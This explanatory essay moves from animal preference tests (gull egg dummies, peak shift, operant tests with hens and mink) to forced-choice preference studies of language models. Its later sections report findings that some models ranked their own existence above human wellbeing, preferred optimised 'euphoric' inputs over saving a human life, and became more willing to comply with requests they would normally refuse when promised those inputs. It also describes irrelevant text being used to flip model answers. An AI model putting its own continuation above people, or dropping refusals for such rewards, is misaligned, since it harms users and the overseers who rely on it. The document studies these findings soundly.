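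A fish that spends its time beside male B may like B or may be avoiding male A at the other end of the tank. A tank with a third, empty arm separates these explanations, because a fish that only wants to avoid A can go there. The experimenter can also show one male at a time, although animals tend to be less choosy when they have nothing to compare.

Researchers who study small freshwater fish commonly treat time spent near a male as a sign of mate choice, as Rowland did with his sticklebacks. In at least one species, researchers have checked this measure against actual matings. Powell and Rosenthal warn that the check may not hold for a related species, or even for another population. They favour testing the same preference in several settings. Female pygmy swordtails, for example, preferred blue males to gold ones in open water, in a tank with live males behind barriers, and in animations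 on a screen. Gold males are more aggressive, so tests with live males could not show whether females preferred blue or avoided aggression. The animations could separate the two explanations because the researchers gave males of both colours the same behaviour.

A report of a preference should therefore name the response and the setting. For example, "incubating herring gulls roll green eggs into the nest first" is a narrower claim than "herring gulls prefer green".

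### Making the animal pay

A gull gives up almost nothing by choosing the green egg over the brown one, so the choice alone doesn't show that it cares much. Farm animal welfare researchers have a practical reason to find out how much animals care, since a farmer who can afford one improvement wants to know which one the animals value most. Since the early 1970s, researchers have offered animals choices of bedding, flooring, light and temperature. In *The science of animal suffering*, Marian Dawkins, an Oxford biologist known for her work on what hens want from their housing, argues that researchers can study suffering by finding out what animals want and don't want, without first solving the problem of consciousness.

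Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, list the questions that such tests can answer: whether an animal wants something or wants to avoid it, whether it wants it more than an alternative, how strongly, and whether the answer changes with the animal's condition or surroundings. A plain choice test addresses whether the animal wants one thing more than another. To measure strength, researchers often use an *operant test*, in which the animal has to work for what it wants, for example by pecking a key or pushing a door.

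Suppose a hen can walk into a pen with a litter floor or one with a bare wire floor, and she walks into the one with litter. She may like litter, or she may favour one side, as the gulls did, and the litter may happen to be on that side. The experimenter puts a door in front of the litter and makes it a little heavier every day. Let *v* be what litter is worth to the hen compared with wire, *e* the effect of habits and accidents, and *p* the weight of the door, all in grams. The hen goes in when *v* + *e* is greater than *p*.

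When the door weighs nothing, the hen's choice shows only that *v* + *e* is greater than zero. If habits and accidents can be worth up to 100 g, *v* could be −90, meaning she slightly dislikes litter. If she still pushes the door when it weighs 600 g, *v* must be greater than 500. A bias that could explain her whole choice at the weightless door now changes the estimate only slightly. Adding weight also reveals differences in how strongly she wants things. A hen might take both litter and a perch when the door weighs nothing, yet push 600 g for the litter and only 150 g for the perch.

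*Using economic techniques* reports a test of this kind with mink raised in barren, farm-style cages. The mink could push through doors to reach various resources. The researchers kept each door weight for seven days, and the weights ranged from zero to more than the average mink's body weight of roughly 2 kg. The mink worked hardest for water to swim in. Because they had grown up with so little, this preference was probably latent until they had access to a pool.

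The researchers compared four measures of preference, which mostly agreed. Such agreement also matters when testing the preferences of language models. The researchers then took resources away and measured the mink's output of corticosteroids, which are stress hormones. The economic measures predicted how much the hormones would rise. This is stronger support than agreement among the measures alone, because hormone levels don't depend on how the mink respond to doors.

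*Elasticity* is the percentage by which an animal cuts its use of something for each 1% rise in price, which here means effort. A low figure suggests that the animal finds the thing hard to give up, but it can mislead if the price leaves out the effort of getting there. Suppose that a mink cuts its visits to the pool by 10% when the weight of the door rises from 100 g to 200 g. The price has doubled, so elasticity seems to be 0.1. But if walking to the door takes as much effort as pushing 500 g, the full price has risen from 600 g to 700 g, or 17%, and the elasticity is 0.6. *Using economic techniques* found that baseline costs did affect elasticity, as they do for human shoppers. The reservation price, the highest price that the animal will accept, doesn't depend on percentages. It still leaves out the walk, so the experimenter should put every resource the same distance away.

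A measurement of how strongly an animal prefers something also applies only to the time when it was taken. *What do animals want* points out that the strength of a preference changes with the time of day, age and season, which makes it hard to say what a whole species needs. If the experimenter tests litter at dawn and perches at dusk, the comparison may be worthless. Testing both at the same hour on alternate days removes this problem, but not the effect of the season.

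Measuring how hard an animal will work for a dummy also cannot correct for a flaw in the dummy. If gulls love smooth paint and the only green egg happens to be smooth, they will work hard for it, and their effort will make the mistaken conclusion that they prefer green look more secure. The experimenter needs several green eggs, painted separately. If gulls do prefer green, they should work about equally hard for each.

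## Extending a measured gradient to options not yet tested

On average, the Groningen gulls' preference for larger eggs was still rising at the largest size tested. An experimenter can't build every possible egg, so she has to predict some responses from those she has measured.

Predicting the response to an option between two tested ones is fairly safe. If gulls take a 100 mm egg in 60% of trials and a 120 mm egg in 70%, about 65% is a good guess for 110 mm. Predicting the response to an option beyond the tested range is harder because it depends on why the gradient rises, and several explanations fit the same measurements but lead to different predictions there.

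### Mistakes that cost nothing

One explanation, which Staddon (1975) argued for in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, is that natural selection acts against errors only on the side where mistakes are harmful, so the response can drift on the other side.

Suppose the imaginary shorebird, whose full-sized eggs are 44 mm long, nests on a beach covered with rounded pebbles of 20 to 30 mm. A bird that rolls in anything roundish fills its nest with stones, so selection favours birds that respond weakly to small objects. But nothing egg-shaped on the beach is longer than 44 mm, so a preference for giant eggs, like the plovers' preference for bold spots, does the bird no harm.

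This is a reason to look for supernormal eggs among those larger than the bird's own, but it does not show whether any exist. The experimenter could check the reasoning on a beach where a larger species also nests and its eggs often roll about. A bird that preferred large eggs would waste effort on them there, so the preference should peak close to the bird's own egg size.

Drift alone also doesn't explain why so many preferences keep rising just past the natural range. Experiments on learning show one way this can happen.

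### Peak shift

In an experiment H. M. Hanson published in 1959, pigeons got food for pecking at a disc lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres (nm), but not when the light had a slightly longer wavelength. When Hanson then showed them a range of wavelengths, they pecked most at about 540 nm, which had never earned them food and was further from the longer, unrewarded wavelength than 550 nm was.

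Psychologists call this *peak shift*, and Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe it as a widespread and consistent finding in animal learning. Stevenson (1966) found it in pigeons that had learned to peck at 550 nm but not at 574 nm. The birds pecked most at 538 and 544 nm in a test that left out the unrewarded colour, so the shift didn't depend on seeing that colour again.

The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward makes the animal respond to the rewarded value and, less strongly, to values near it. Lack of reward makes it hold back at the unrewarded value and, less strongly, at values near it. The strength of the animal's response to any value is the first tendency minus the second.

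Let *x* be the distance from the rewarded value, and put the unrewarded value at *x* = −1. If both tendencies follow bell curves of the same width, and the tendency to hold back is half as strong, the net response is

*f*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − 0.5 exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

| *x* | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
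| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The peak moves because the first curve is flat at its top, while the second is still falling steeply there. A small step away from the unrewarded value therefore barely reduces the animal's tendency to respond but considerably reduces its tendency to hold back. The peak lies where the two slopes are equal, which is where *x* = 0.5(*x* + 1) exp(−*x* − 0.5), or *x* ≈ 0.29.

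If each bell curve for Stevenson's pigeons has a standard deviation of 24 nm, the unrewarded 574 nm is one standard deviation from the rewarded 550 nm. The model then puts the peak 0.29 × 24, or 7 nm, below the rewarded colour, at 543 nm. This falls between the 538 and 544 nm that Stevenson observed. The agreement is only encouraging, because the 24 nm width was chosen for convenience rather than measured.

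Suppose that an experimenter has measured the response only at −1, −0.5 and 0, found 0.11, 0.44 and 0.70, and drawn a straight line through the last two points. The line predicts 0.95 at *x* = 0.5, where the model gives 0.72, and 2.23 at *x* = 3, where the model gives 0.01. She would expect the dummy at *x* = 3 to draw three times the response to the rewarded value, but the animal would hardly react to it. The response rose by 0.33 over the first half-unit and by only 0.26 over the second, which is a sign that the gradient is not straight, but with a few dozen trials at each point she could easily miss a difference that small.

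The position of the peak also depends on the animal's history. If the unrewarded value is two units away instead of one, the peak moves to only 0.11, and at three units it barely moves. If the tendency to hold back is as strong as the tendency to respond, the peak moves to 0.54, and the response there is 42% higher than at the rewarded value. A laboratory experimenter knows what the animal has learned to avoid, because she trained it. A wild gull may have learned from its own eggs, pebbles or other gulls' nests, and its species may have inherited a bias from conditions that no longer exist.

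A chooser can also change its method during the test. Livesey and McLaren found that people can begin by responding to physical similarity and then switch to a rule they can state as the test gives them more information. People going by similarity will respond less and less to colours further from the rewarded one, while those who have decided that "the greener one is right" may respond more and more. The early trials would then be a poor guide to the later ones, even for the same person and the same colours.

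### Where gradients peak and where they keep rising

Spence's model always predicts that the response eventually falls as stimuli move further from the trained ones. So does any theory in which the response depends on how similar a new object is to a familiar one, because nothing can be more similar to an object than the object itself. This prediction holds well for colour but poorly for loudness and brightness.

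In 1975, Huff, Sherman and Cohn tested two groups of rats. One group was rewarded for responding to noise at 87 decibels but not at 78, and the other group had the reverse. In both groups, the response rose from the unrewarded noise level to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it, so the rats rewarded at 87 decibels responded more to even louder noise, and those rewarded at 78 responded more to even quieter noise.

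Spence's model can fit the gradient between 78 and 87 decibels. But if one unit is 9 decibels, it predicts that rats rewarded at 87 will respond less at 96 than at 87, in the ratio 0.54 to 0.70. An experimenter who tested no higher than 87 decibels would have had no evidence against the model.

In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist offered an explanation that starts from the sense organs. They described each stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare two stimuli, they multiplied each cell's two activations and added up the products to get the *overlap*. The example below uses invented numbers. An eye has two receptors, and the animal has learned to respond to a light that activates them at 0.6 and 0.2.

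| Light | Activation of the two receptors | Distance from the learned light | Overlap with the learned light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned light | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brighter light | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Light of another colour | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The two new lights are equally far from the learned one, so a theory based on distance predicts the same drop in response to both. The overlap is higher for the brighter light than for the learned light. If the animal's response follows overlap, it will respond more to the brighter light than to the learned one, and less to the light of another colour.

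When the animal has also learned not to respond to something, Ghirlanda and Enquist subtract the overlap with the unrewarded stimulus from the overlap with the rewarded one. If *n* and *p* are the receptor activations for the unrewarded and the rewarded stimulus, any stimulus on the straight line through them is *n* + *t*(*p* − *n*), with *t* = 0 at the unrewarded one and *t* = 1 at the rewarded one. The difference in overlap is then *t* times the squared distance between *n* and *p*, plus a constant. It increases with *t*, so the response should keep rising until the receptors can't become any more or less active. This matches the results for the rats in both groups. However, the formula predicts only the order of the responses, not how much stronger the response to the next dummy will be.

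The account also predicts a steadily rising gradient in some cases where total intensity stays constant. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed an experiment with two white lamps, in which an animal gets a reward when the left lamp is dim and the right one bright, but not when they are the other way round. It should then respond even more when the left lamp is dimmer and the right one brighter than in training. They thought the plovers' preference for black spots on white might be an example, since those dummies have darker spots and a lighter background than real eggs. However, they didn't regard the plover experiment as conclusive.

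*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed evidence from ethology and psychology on learned and inherited responses in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people. It distinguished two types of dimension. Along the first type, a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation across the sense organ, as when a light changes colour but not brightness. These gradients peak close to familiar values, and the peak isn't much higher than the response to those values. Along the second type, intensity dimensions, the amount of stimulation itself changes. These gradients often rise steadily, and some unfamiliar values draw a much stronger response than any familiar one.

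The review found that bell curves describe the gradients for rearrangement better than exponential curves do. It also found no difference in principle between the biases that psychologists call peak shift and those that ethologists call supernormal stimulation. If so, a species' history can bias its responses in the way that training biases a pigeon's, and an experimenter can learn about inherited preferences from experiments on learned ones.

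Classifying a dimension, for example as an intensity, is useful but isn't enough to predict how animals will respond to untested values. In the Groningen tests, herring gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two grey eggs, as expected if brightness is an intensity, but they didn't reliably prefer a white egg to darker ones. An experimenter who had tested every shade except white would have wrongly predicted a preference for white. Male grayling butterflies made more pursuit flights toward darker dummy females. According to *A model for non monotonic intensity coding*, behaviour can favour an intermediate intensity, either innately or through learning, even though receptors respond more strongly to every increase.

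Egg size is harder to classify than colour or loudness. A larger egg stimulates more of the gull's retina, so it resembles a more intense stimulus. It also moves the egg's outline to different receptors, as a rearrangement does. The gradient's steady rise up to 140 mm suggests that the first effect is stronger, but this may not hold at 210 mm.

### Hidden preferences in artificial neural networks

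Researchers can also study untested options with an artificial neural network, whose entire history they control. Such a network is a program made of simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections. Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, used one to represent a female bird choosing a mate.

The network was tiny compared with an animal's brain or a present-day language model. Its "eye" was a six-by-six grid of cells, which fed ten intermediate units and one output unit. It was trained to accept a crude image of a long-tailed bird, representing a male of its own species, and to reject a short-tailed one. It then responded more strongly to some new images, including birds with even longer tails, than to the male it had learned to accept. Enquist and Arak concluded that recognition mechanisms have "inevitable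 biases in response", and that these biases could explain why males evolve exaggerated ornaments.

*Hidden preferences and the evolution of signals*, a companion study of the same year, trained networks representing pollinating insects to tell apart flowers with petals of different lengths. Training again left the networks with a bias. A *hidden preference* is a latent preference that appears as a by-product of learning or evolving to recognise something else.

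Masashi Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa tested the claim that these biases are inevitable. They built a network of the same design and trained it on the same bird images (Kamo 2000, *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*). They began with 20 networks whose connections had random strengths. In each generation, every network saw 50 correct males, 50 males of the wrong species and 50 random patterns. It gained a point for accepting a correct male and lost one for accepting anything else. The best ten networks each left two copies with small random changes, and the process ran for 10,000 generations.

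The trained networks accepted the correct male, with a tail two squares long, in 98.1% of presentations and the wrong male, with a one-square tail, in 2.6%. They often accepted a male with a three-square tail, but less often than the correct one. To check for a smaller shift in preference, Kamo and his co-workers then used a grey square to make tails of in-between lengths. The networks still accepted the two-square tail most often.

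They also varied the training. When they replaced the random patterns in every generation, the networks learned poorly and still accepted the wrong male about 20% of the time. When the random patterns had only two filled squares, the networks accepted a bird with enlarged wings almost as often as the correct male. No version produced a clear supernormal response. They suspected that Enquist and Arak had stopped training too early or chosen the random patterns badly, but the 1993 paper didn't describe its procedure in enough detail for them to tell.

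Kamo's thesis calls the 1993 result "completely wrong", which goes too far. The replication shows that careful training can avoid supernormal responses, but not that they are rare in less thorough learners, and few animals get 10,000 rounds of correction with 150 examples each. Kamo's explanation works only if the networks' rejection of one-square tails hardly extended to two-square tails. Like Spence, Kamo adds a tendency to accept the correct male to a tendency to reject the wrong one, and in Spence's model that sum peaks beyond the rewarded value unless the tendency to reject has almost vanished at that value.

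Kamo's later simulations did find untrained preferences. A network that had learned to accept single tones with their natural overtones, and to reject noise, preferred consonant chords to dissonant ones, although túngara frogs showed no such preference. Another network that had learned to accept one consonant chord and reject one dissonant chord didn't extend this preference to other chords. Someone who knew only how the networks were trained might well have predicted the opposite in both cases.

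Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that such simple networks may mislead biologists about real animals. Seth Bullock and Dave Cliff made a more specific objection to a 1994 simulation in which Enquist and Arak let networks and coloured patterns evolve together. Each pattern was a five-by-five grid of squares, which the networks had to recognise in nine positions and at four angles, 90 degrees apart. Symmetrical patterns evolved, and Enquist and Arak proposed that the need to recognise objects from any angle produces a general preference for symmetry.

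Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated the simulation and also got symmetrical patterns. When they then showed the patterns at 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, the patterns evolved towards a single bold colour, and those that started symmetrical lost their symmetry. A pattern that appears only at right angles is easy to recognise if it looks the same after each quarter turn, while one that appears at many angles is easiest to recognise if it is the same all over. The preference was for uniformity, and the unusual choice of angles had made it look like a preference for symmetry.

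Bullock and Cliff also doubted whether the 1994 simulation should have included mirror images, since animals rarely see a pattern and then its reflection. *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models* (Bullock and Cliff, 1996) reports in a footnote Enquist's reply that an animal might see first one side of a thin tropical fish and then the other. Accepting this reply doesn't restore the original result, because the patterns stayed uniform even when Bullock and Cliff added mirror images to the version with 16 angles.

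They also noted that simple networks tend to favour extreme inputs, and that the rule for random changes in this simulation pushed colours towards the ends of their range. The bright colours that evolved could therefore come from the program and have no counterpart in nature. Before using a network to predict an animal's hidden preferences, a researcher has to rule out that those preferences occur only in the network.

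Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) came closest to an answer in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*. They trained networks on the same tasks that animals had learned in published experiments, then gave the networks the same tests. The networks reproduced the animals' generalisation, peak shifts and responses to intensity. This is better evidence than the bird images because it includes a comparison with real animals. But the animals' results were already known. Predicting how an animal will respond to an untested dummy is harder, and a network that matches the animal on old dummies could still fail on a new one.

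### Choosing the next dummy

The most useful dummy to build next is one for which the competing explanations predict clearly different responses. The 66 mm egg did this for the shorebird's two rules. With the rats, any noise between 78 and 87 decibels would have been a poor choice, but 96 decibels separated Spence's model from the overlap account.

For the gulls, she might fit both a bell curve and a steadily rising curve to the retrieval rates for eggs up to 140 mm. Suppose that gulls retrieved the 140 mm egg in 80% of trials, and that the curves predict 78% and 83% for a 150 mm egg but 60% and 90% for a 180 mm egg. With 100 trials, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 4 percentage points, so only the 180 mm egg can distinguish the curves. She should write down both predictions before the test, as with the rules for a titration.

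With a longer step, the gull may stop treating the object as an egg. If it retrieves the 180 mm dummy in only 20% of trials, both curves are wrong, and something else, probably fear, has started to affect the response. The experimenter then needs to test sizes between 140 and 180 mm to find where the change begins. If the gull retrieves the dummy in 90% of trials, the result supports the rising curve, which can then be trusted somewhat at 190 mm but not much at 300 mm.

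## Constructed choices for language models

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to write more. A tester can give it a choice like the gull's between two eggs by describing two options and asking it to pick one. A question that makes the model pick is a *forced choice*. Because the tester can describe almost anything, the choice can easily include a *constructed option*, which the tester makes up because it doesn't occur in ordinary use. From many such choices, the tester infers the model's *valuation* of each option, which is how strongly the model favours or avoids it relative to others.

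In some ways a language model is an easier subject than a gull. Researchers can ask each question in a new conversation, so nothing carries over from earlier trials. The model can't tire of an option it has seen too often, as Tinbergen's chicks did, or favour the left because the better option was there last time, as a gull choosing between eggs might.

### From choices to a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions, labelled A and B, asked each model which it would prefer, and told it to answer with only the letter.

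Five hundred descriptions make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so a program picked each new pair by estimating which would be most informative. For the same number of questions, this gave a more accurate scale than random pairs did. Baerends and Drent chose pairs for their gulls in much the same way, but without a written rule.

To turn the choices into a scale, Mazeika and his co-workers used a method named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each option has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*. Whenever the option comes up, its value on that occasion is a random draw from a bell curve with that average and spread, and the model picks whichever option has the higher draw. The chance that it picks A over B is then

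P(A over B) = Φ((*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and both spreads are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the model picks A 76% of the time. If both spreads are 3, the fraction falls to 0.24 and the model picks A only 59% of the time, although the gap between the averages is the same.

In practice, researchers work backwards from the recorded percentages to the *μ* and *σ* of every option, much as in the "modern scaling program" that Delius wanted for the gull data.

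A tester can also check the fitted scale's predictions. Suppose A is 1 above B, B is 1 above C, and all the spreads are 1. The model should pick A over B and B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. If it picked A over C only 70% of the time, no single scale could fit all three figures, whatever its averages and spreads.

The formula depends only on the gaps between options. Adding 10 to every average leaves every percentage unchanged, so the scale shows that the model ranks A above B but not whether it considers either good. For example, a model that has to choose between two disasters may rank one higher even if it wants neither.

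### Which option comes first

Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the list, much as gulls favour one side of the nest. Suppose a model picks A 90% of the time when the prompt lists it first and 62% of the time when the prompt lists it second. The average is 76%, as in the example above. A tester who always listed A first would calculate a gap of 1.8 between A and B, and one who always listed it second would calculate 0.4. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

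Pooling stops the bias from favouring either option, but it makes the preference look slightly weaker than it is. If we treat first place as worth a fixed amount *b*, as we did with the gull's favourite side, the gap plus *b* is 1.81 and the gap minus *b* is 0.43, so the gap is 1.12 and *b* is 0.69. The pooled 76% gives a gap of only 1.

A stronger bias can hide a preference entirely. A model that always answers "A" picks each option half the time over the two orders, so it looks indifferent. The same happened with the imaginary gull, whose liking for green disappeared when the experimenter swapped sides. Including *b* in the fit solves the problem only if the model sometimes picks the second option. If it never does, the tester has to improve the second option until the model switches, as in a titration.

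### How consistent the answers are

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answered more decisively than smaller ones, and more consistently when the wording or order changed. Decisive answers could still be arbitrary, so they also counted cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The three choices can come out in eight ways, two of them cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, and reported some unwelcome values, with some models ranking their own existence above human wellbeing.

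A lack of cycles is weaker evidence of values than this suggests, because any chooser that ranks options by one fixed rule avoids cycles. Someone who sorts cities by population will never produce a cycle, but may not want to live in the largest city. A model that ranked outcomes by how good most writers would call them would look just as coherent.

A test that resembles titration found much less order. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt instructed the model to maximise its points and stated that choosing 3 would bring a penalty of strength 0 to 10, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. They asked each question 50 times at each strength.

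If a model picks 3 when the penalty is weak and stops when it is strong, the strength at which it picks 3 half the time measures how much penalty the extra points offset. The researchers tested eight models on six kinds of penalty or reward, 48 combinations in all. In 23, the strength had a statistically significant effect on the choices, and in 15 the switch fell within the tested range. But they classed only five as coherent trade-offs, and in 26 they could detect no trade-off.

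The two studies are compatible. A model may consistently say that it prefers free time to deletion and still play for points when the prompt tells it to. Always picking 3 may show how closely the model follows instructions and little about how it values deletion. The model may also treat the threatened deletion as fiction, which is a reason to test choices that have real consequences.

Penalty strength 0 served as a control, like a dummy that differs only in its label. At that strength, choosing 3 has no bad consequence, so a model that still avoids 3 is reacting to a word such as "shutdown". Mikaelson and her co-workers had reason to worry about such reactions. When Keeling and colleagues threatened models with pain in an earlier study, some models seemed to treat "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely".

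### Choosing between conversations

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, asked models to compare conversations to measure their *functional wellbeing*. This is how far a system behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, describes the procedure in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), where he reviews three studies of this kind in detail.

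Ren and his co-workers put two transcripts into the model's input, laid out as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They ran this comparison, or a version with images or sound, on 56 models and fitted the same kind of scale. Separately, they asked models to rate from 1 to 7 how happy a single conversation had made them. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the ratings and the scale was 0.47, so one measure accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. Agreement was closer in larger models.

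They also estimated a zero point, which the basic formula can't provide, to separate conversations the model would rather have had from those it would rather have avoided. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* website lists average scores for many kinds of conversation. Creative or intellectual work scored +1.32, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules −1.63.

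A third measure was whether models ended a conversation, which the researchers told them they could do at any point by calling a function. Models tended to end conversations that scored low on the scale, though Williams notes that the link was much stronger in some models than in others.

None of these measures is as independent of the others as the stress hormones were in the mink study. The choices and the ratings are closely related, since both are answers to questions about happiness from a system that learned to talk about happiness from human text. Ending the conversation is more independent, but developers train models to recognise inappropriate topics, and a model might leave such conversations because of that training while also having learned to describe them as unpleasant.

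### Searching for the most favoured input

The researchers then searched for inputs that a model would choose over any it receives in ordinary use, and called them *euphorics*. Richard Ren told the news editor Catherina Gioino that they optimised only the model's answer to "what do you prefer, A or B" (Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*).

Researchers constructed three kinds of choices for language models. For text, they used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its better outputs, to produce descriptions that the tested model would pick in a hypothetical comparison. The result for one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, described sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. For images, they adjusted the pixels directly. The third kind, a soft prompt, is a series of numbers that goes straight into the model in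 place of the codes for words, so it needn't match any real text.

The image search starts from random noise. At each step, a computer works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the model's preference for the image, then adjusts all the pixels accordingly. After thousands of steps, the image still looks like coloured static to a person. When the researchers asked models what they saw, the answers included kittens and baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, and a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden.

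This method finds the slope for all 196,608 adjustable numbers in a 256-by-256-pixel colour image at once, whereas an ethologist needs dozens of trials with a gull to measure the slope for a single feature of an egg. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so outside testers can use it only on models that their developers have published.

One model rated an image of static above the statements "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends", according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a blog post on the study. *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that ran the study, reports that models preferred descriptions of cosy afternoons to curing cancer. In some contrived comparisons, models chose the optimised text over saving a human life.

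The search used only forced choices, but the optimised images also affected other measures. Models that received them rated themselves happier, wrote more cheerfully and were less likely to end the conversation, and their scores on standard tests of ability did not fall. In another experiment, models chose repeatedly among four doors, which led to an optimised favourite, an ordinary pleasant item, an ordinary unpleasant one and an input optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. Over several turns, they settled on the optimised favourite. Gioino adds that models became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them more of the optimised favourite.

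Williams thinks "superstimuli" is a better name for these inputs than "drugs", the researchers' term. A drug acts directly on the internal state, whereas the doors led only to images. In that respect the inputs resemble the giant egg.

A quirk that only made models give the winning letter would have no obvious reason to make their later writing more cheerful, so the change in the other measures suggests that the search found something broader. It may still not be a preference. If a model processes an image as kittens and smiling babies, it would naturally continue with cheerful text, just as it would after a cheerful paragraph. Models chose the optimised image over the ordinary pleasant door, which helps address this possibility. A tester could also match the two options for how cheerful they make the model's writing. If models still chose the optimised image, cheerfulness alone would not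 explain the choice.

An optimised input shows only where the search stopped. That may be a peak in the model's preference, the maximum pixel brightness, or the point where the researchers ended the search. Testers could get a response gradient from the same search by saving the image every few hundred steps and measuring the model's preference for each one. Repeating the search from different random starts would show whether it always leads to the same kind of image.

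### Preference, judgement or role-play

Forced choices alone can't distinguish between several explanations of a model's answers. If a model consistently picks "a stranger recovers from an illness" over "you receive a pet parrot", it might have a preference, meaning that it would bring about the recovery if it could. It might only judge that the recovery is the better outcome, as someone can believe that gold is valuable without wanting any. It might be playing the role of a helpful assistant and giving the answer that character would give. Or the thought of the recovery might put it in a state that works like pleasure.

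Williams argues that the evidence so far does not show that models have anything that works like pleasure or pain, because it fits the other explanations too. He also points out that asking a model which conversation made it happier assumes that it can be happy, which may prompt it to act as if it is. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, made a similar point when he asked Gioino whether the system expresses feelings or plays a character.

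The distinction between pleasure and preference hardly matters for predicting what a system will choose. Williams lists preference as an alternative to pleasure, so a result that fails to show pleasure may still show a preference.

The possibility that the choices express a value judgement matters more, because a model may not act on its judgements. A tester could show a model the same pairs of outcomes twice, asking first which is better for the world and then which it would choose for itself. If the two scales match, the forced choices might measure only judgement, but if they differ, at least one scale measures something else. The optimised inputs already suggest a difference, since a model that repeated common judgements wouldn't judge a cosy afternoon better than a cure for cancer.

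Gilg, Beckmann, Paleka and Butlin (2026), whose work Williams reviews, found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that tracked how much it favoured each task it could choose. Strengthening the pattern artificially led the model to choose tasks it would otherwise have passed over. This goes beyond a fitted scale, which can summarise choices without revealing what produces them. But removing the pattern left ordinary choices nearly unchanged, and the same method had no effect in a larger model. The preferences also changed with the character the model was playing, so results from testing a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant may not hold when a user asks it to play a ruthless trader, for example.

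In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) think researchers can make progress despite such doubts, and they propose three tests for claims about states of this kind. Several measures should agree, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model whose training was meant to change the state should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. They tried this on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Rejecting the model's answers was enough to raise several signs of frustration and make it more likely to break rules, and further training reduced both. They call the results preliminary. The second test is the hardest to pass by imitation. A tester could apply it to preferences by checking whether a fitted scale predicts choices in a different kind of task.

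### Irrelevant text that changes the answer

All of these methods assume that a model's answer depends on the options, but two studies from 2026 show how easily it can depend on something else. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave models an unrelated list of ten animals before asking questions such as whether they preferred the number 5 or the number 7. Using 12,000 random lists, the researchers estimated how much each animal, in each position, shifted the answer toward one option or the other.

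The effects roughly add up on a scale called *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of the two answers. Log-odds of 0 mean that both answers are equally likely. If one animal then adds 0.5 in favour of 7, the chance of 7 rises from 50% to 62%, which is easy to miss. Ten such animals add 5 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to 99.3%. When the researchers built lists of animals that pushed in the same direction, Qwen2.5-14B answered 7 with a probability of 99.3% after one list and 5 with the same probability after another.

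The same technique worked even when the model began with a clear answer. Qwen3-8B answered no to a moral question 94% of the time after a short, unrelated story. When the researchers reworded each sentence of the story without changing its meaning, the model answered yes 99.93% of the time. In Gemma-2-9B, rewording a story about a walk changed the answer to "Are you conscious?" from almost certainly no to almost certainly yes. This is a problem for using a model's reports about itself to check its choices, because the same kind of irrelevant text can change both.

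Some cues were meaningful. One list that led a model to approve of harming one person to prevent five greater harms included a wasp, a rat, a viper and a vulture, while the list that led it to disapprove included a penguin, a red panda and a snow leopard. The unpleasant animals may have set a grim tone. But the animals aren't evidence about the moral question, so the answers can't show that the model has a settled view of it.

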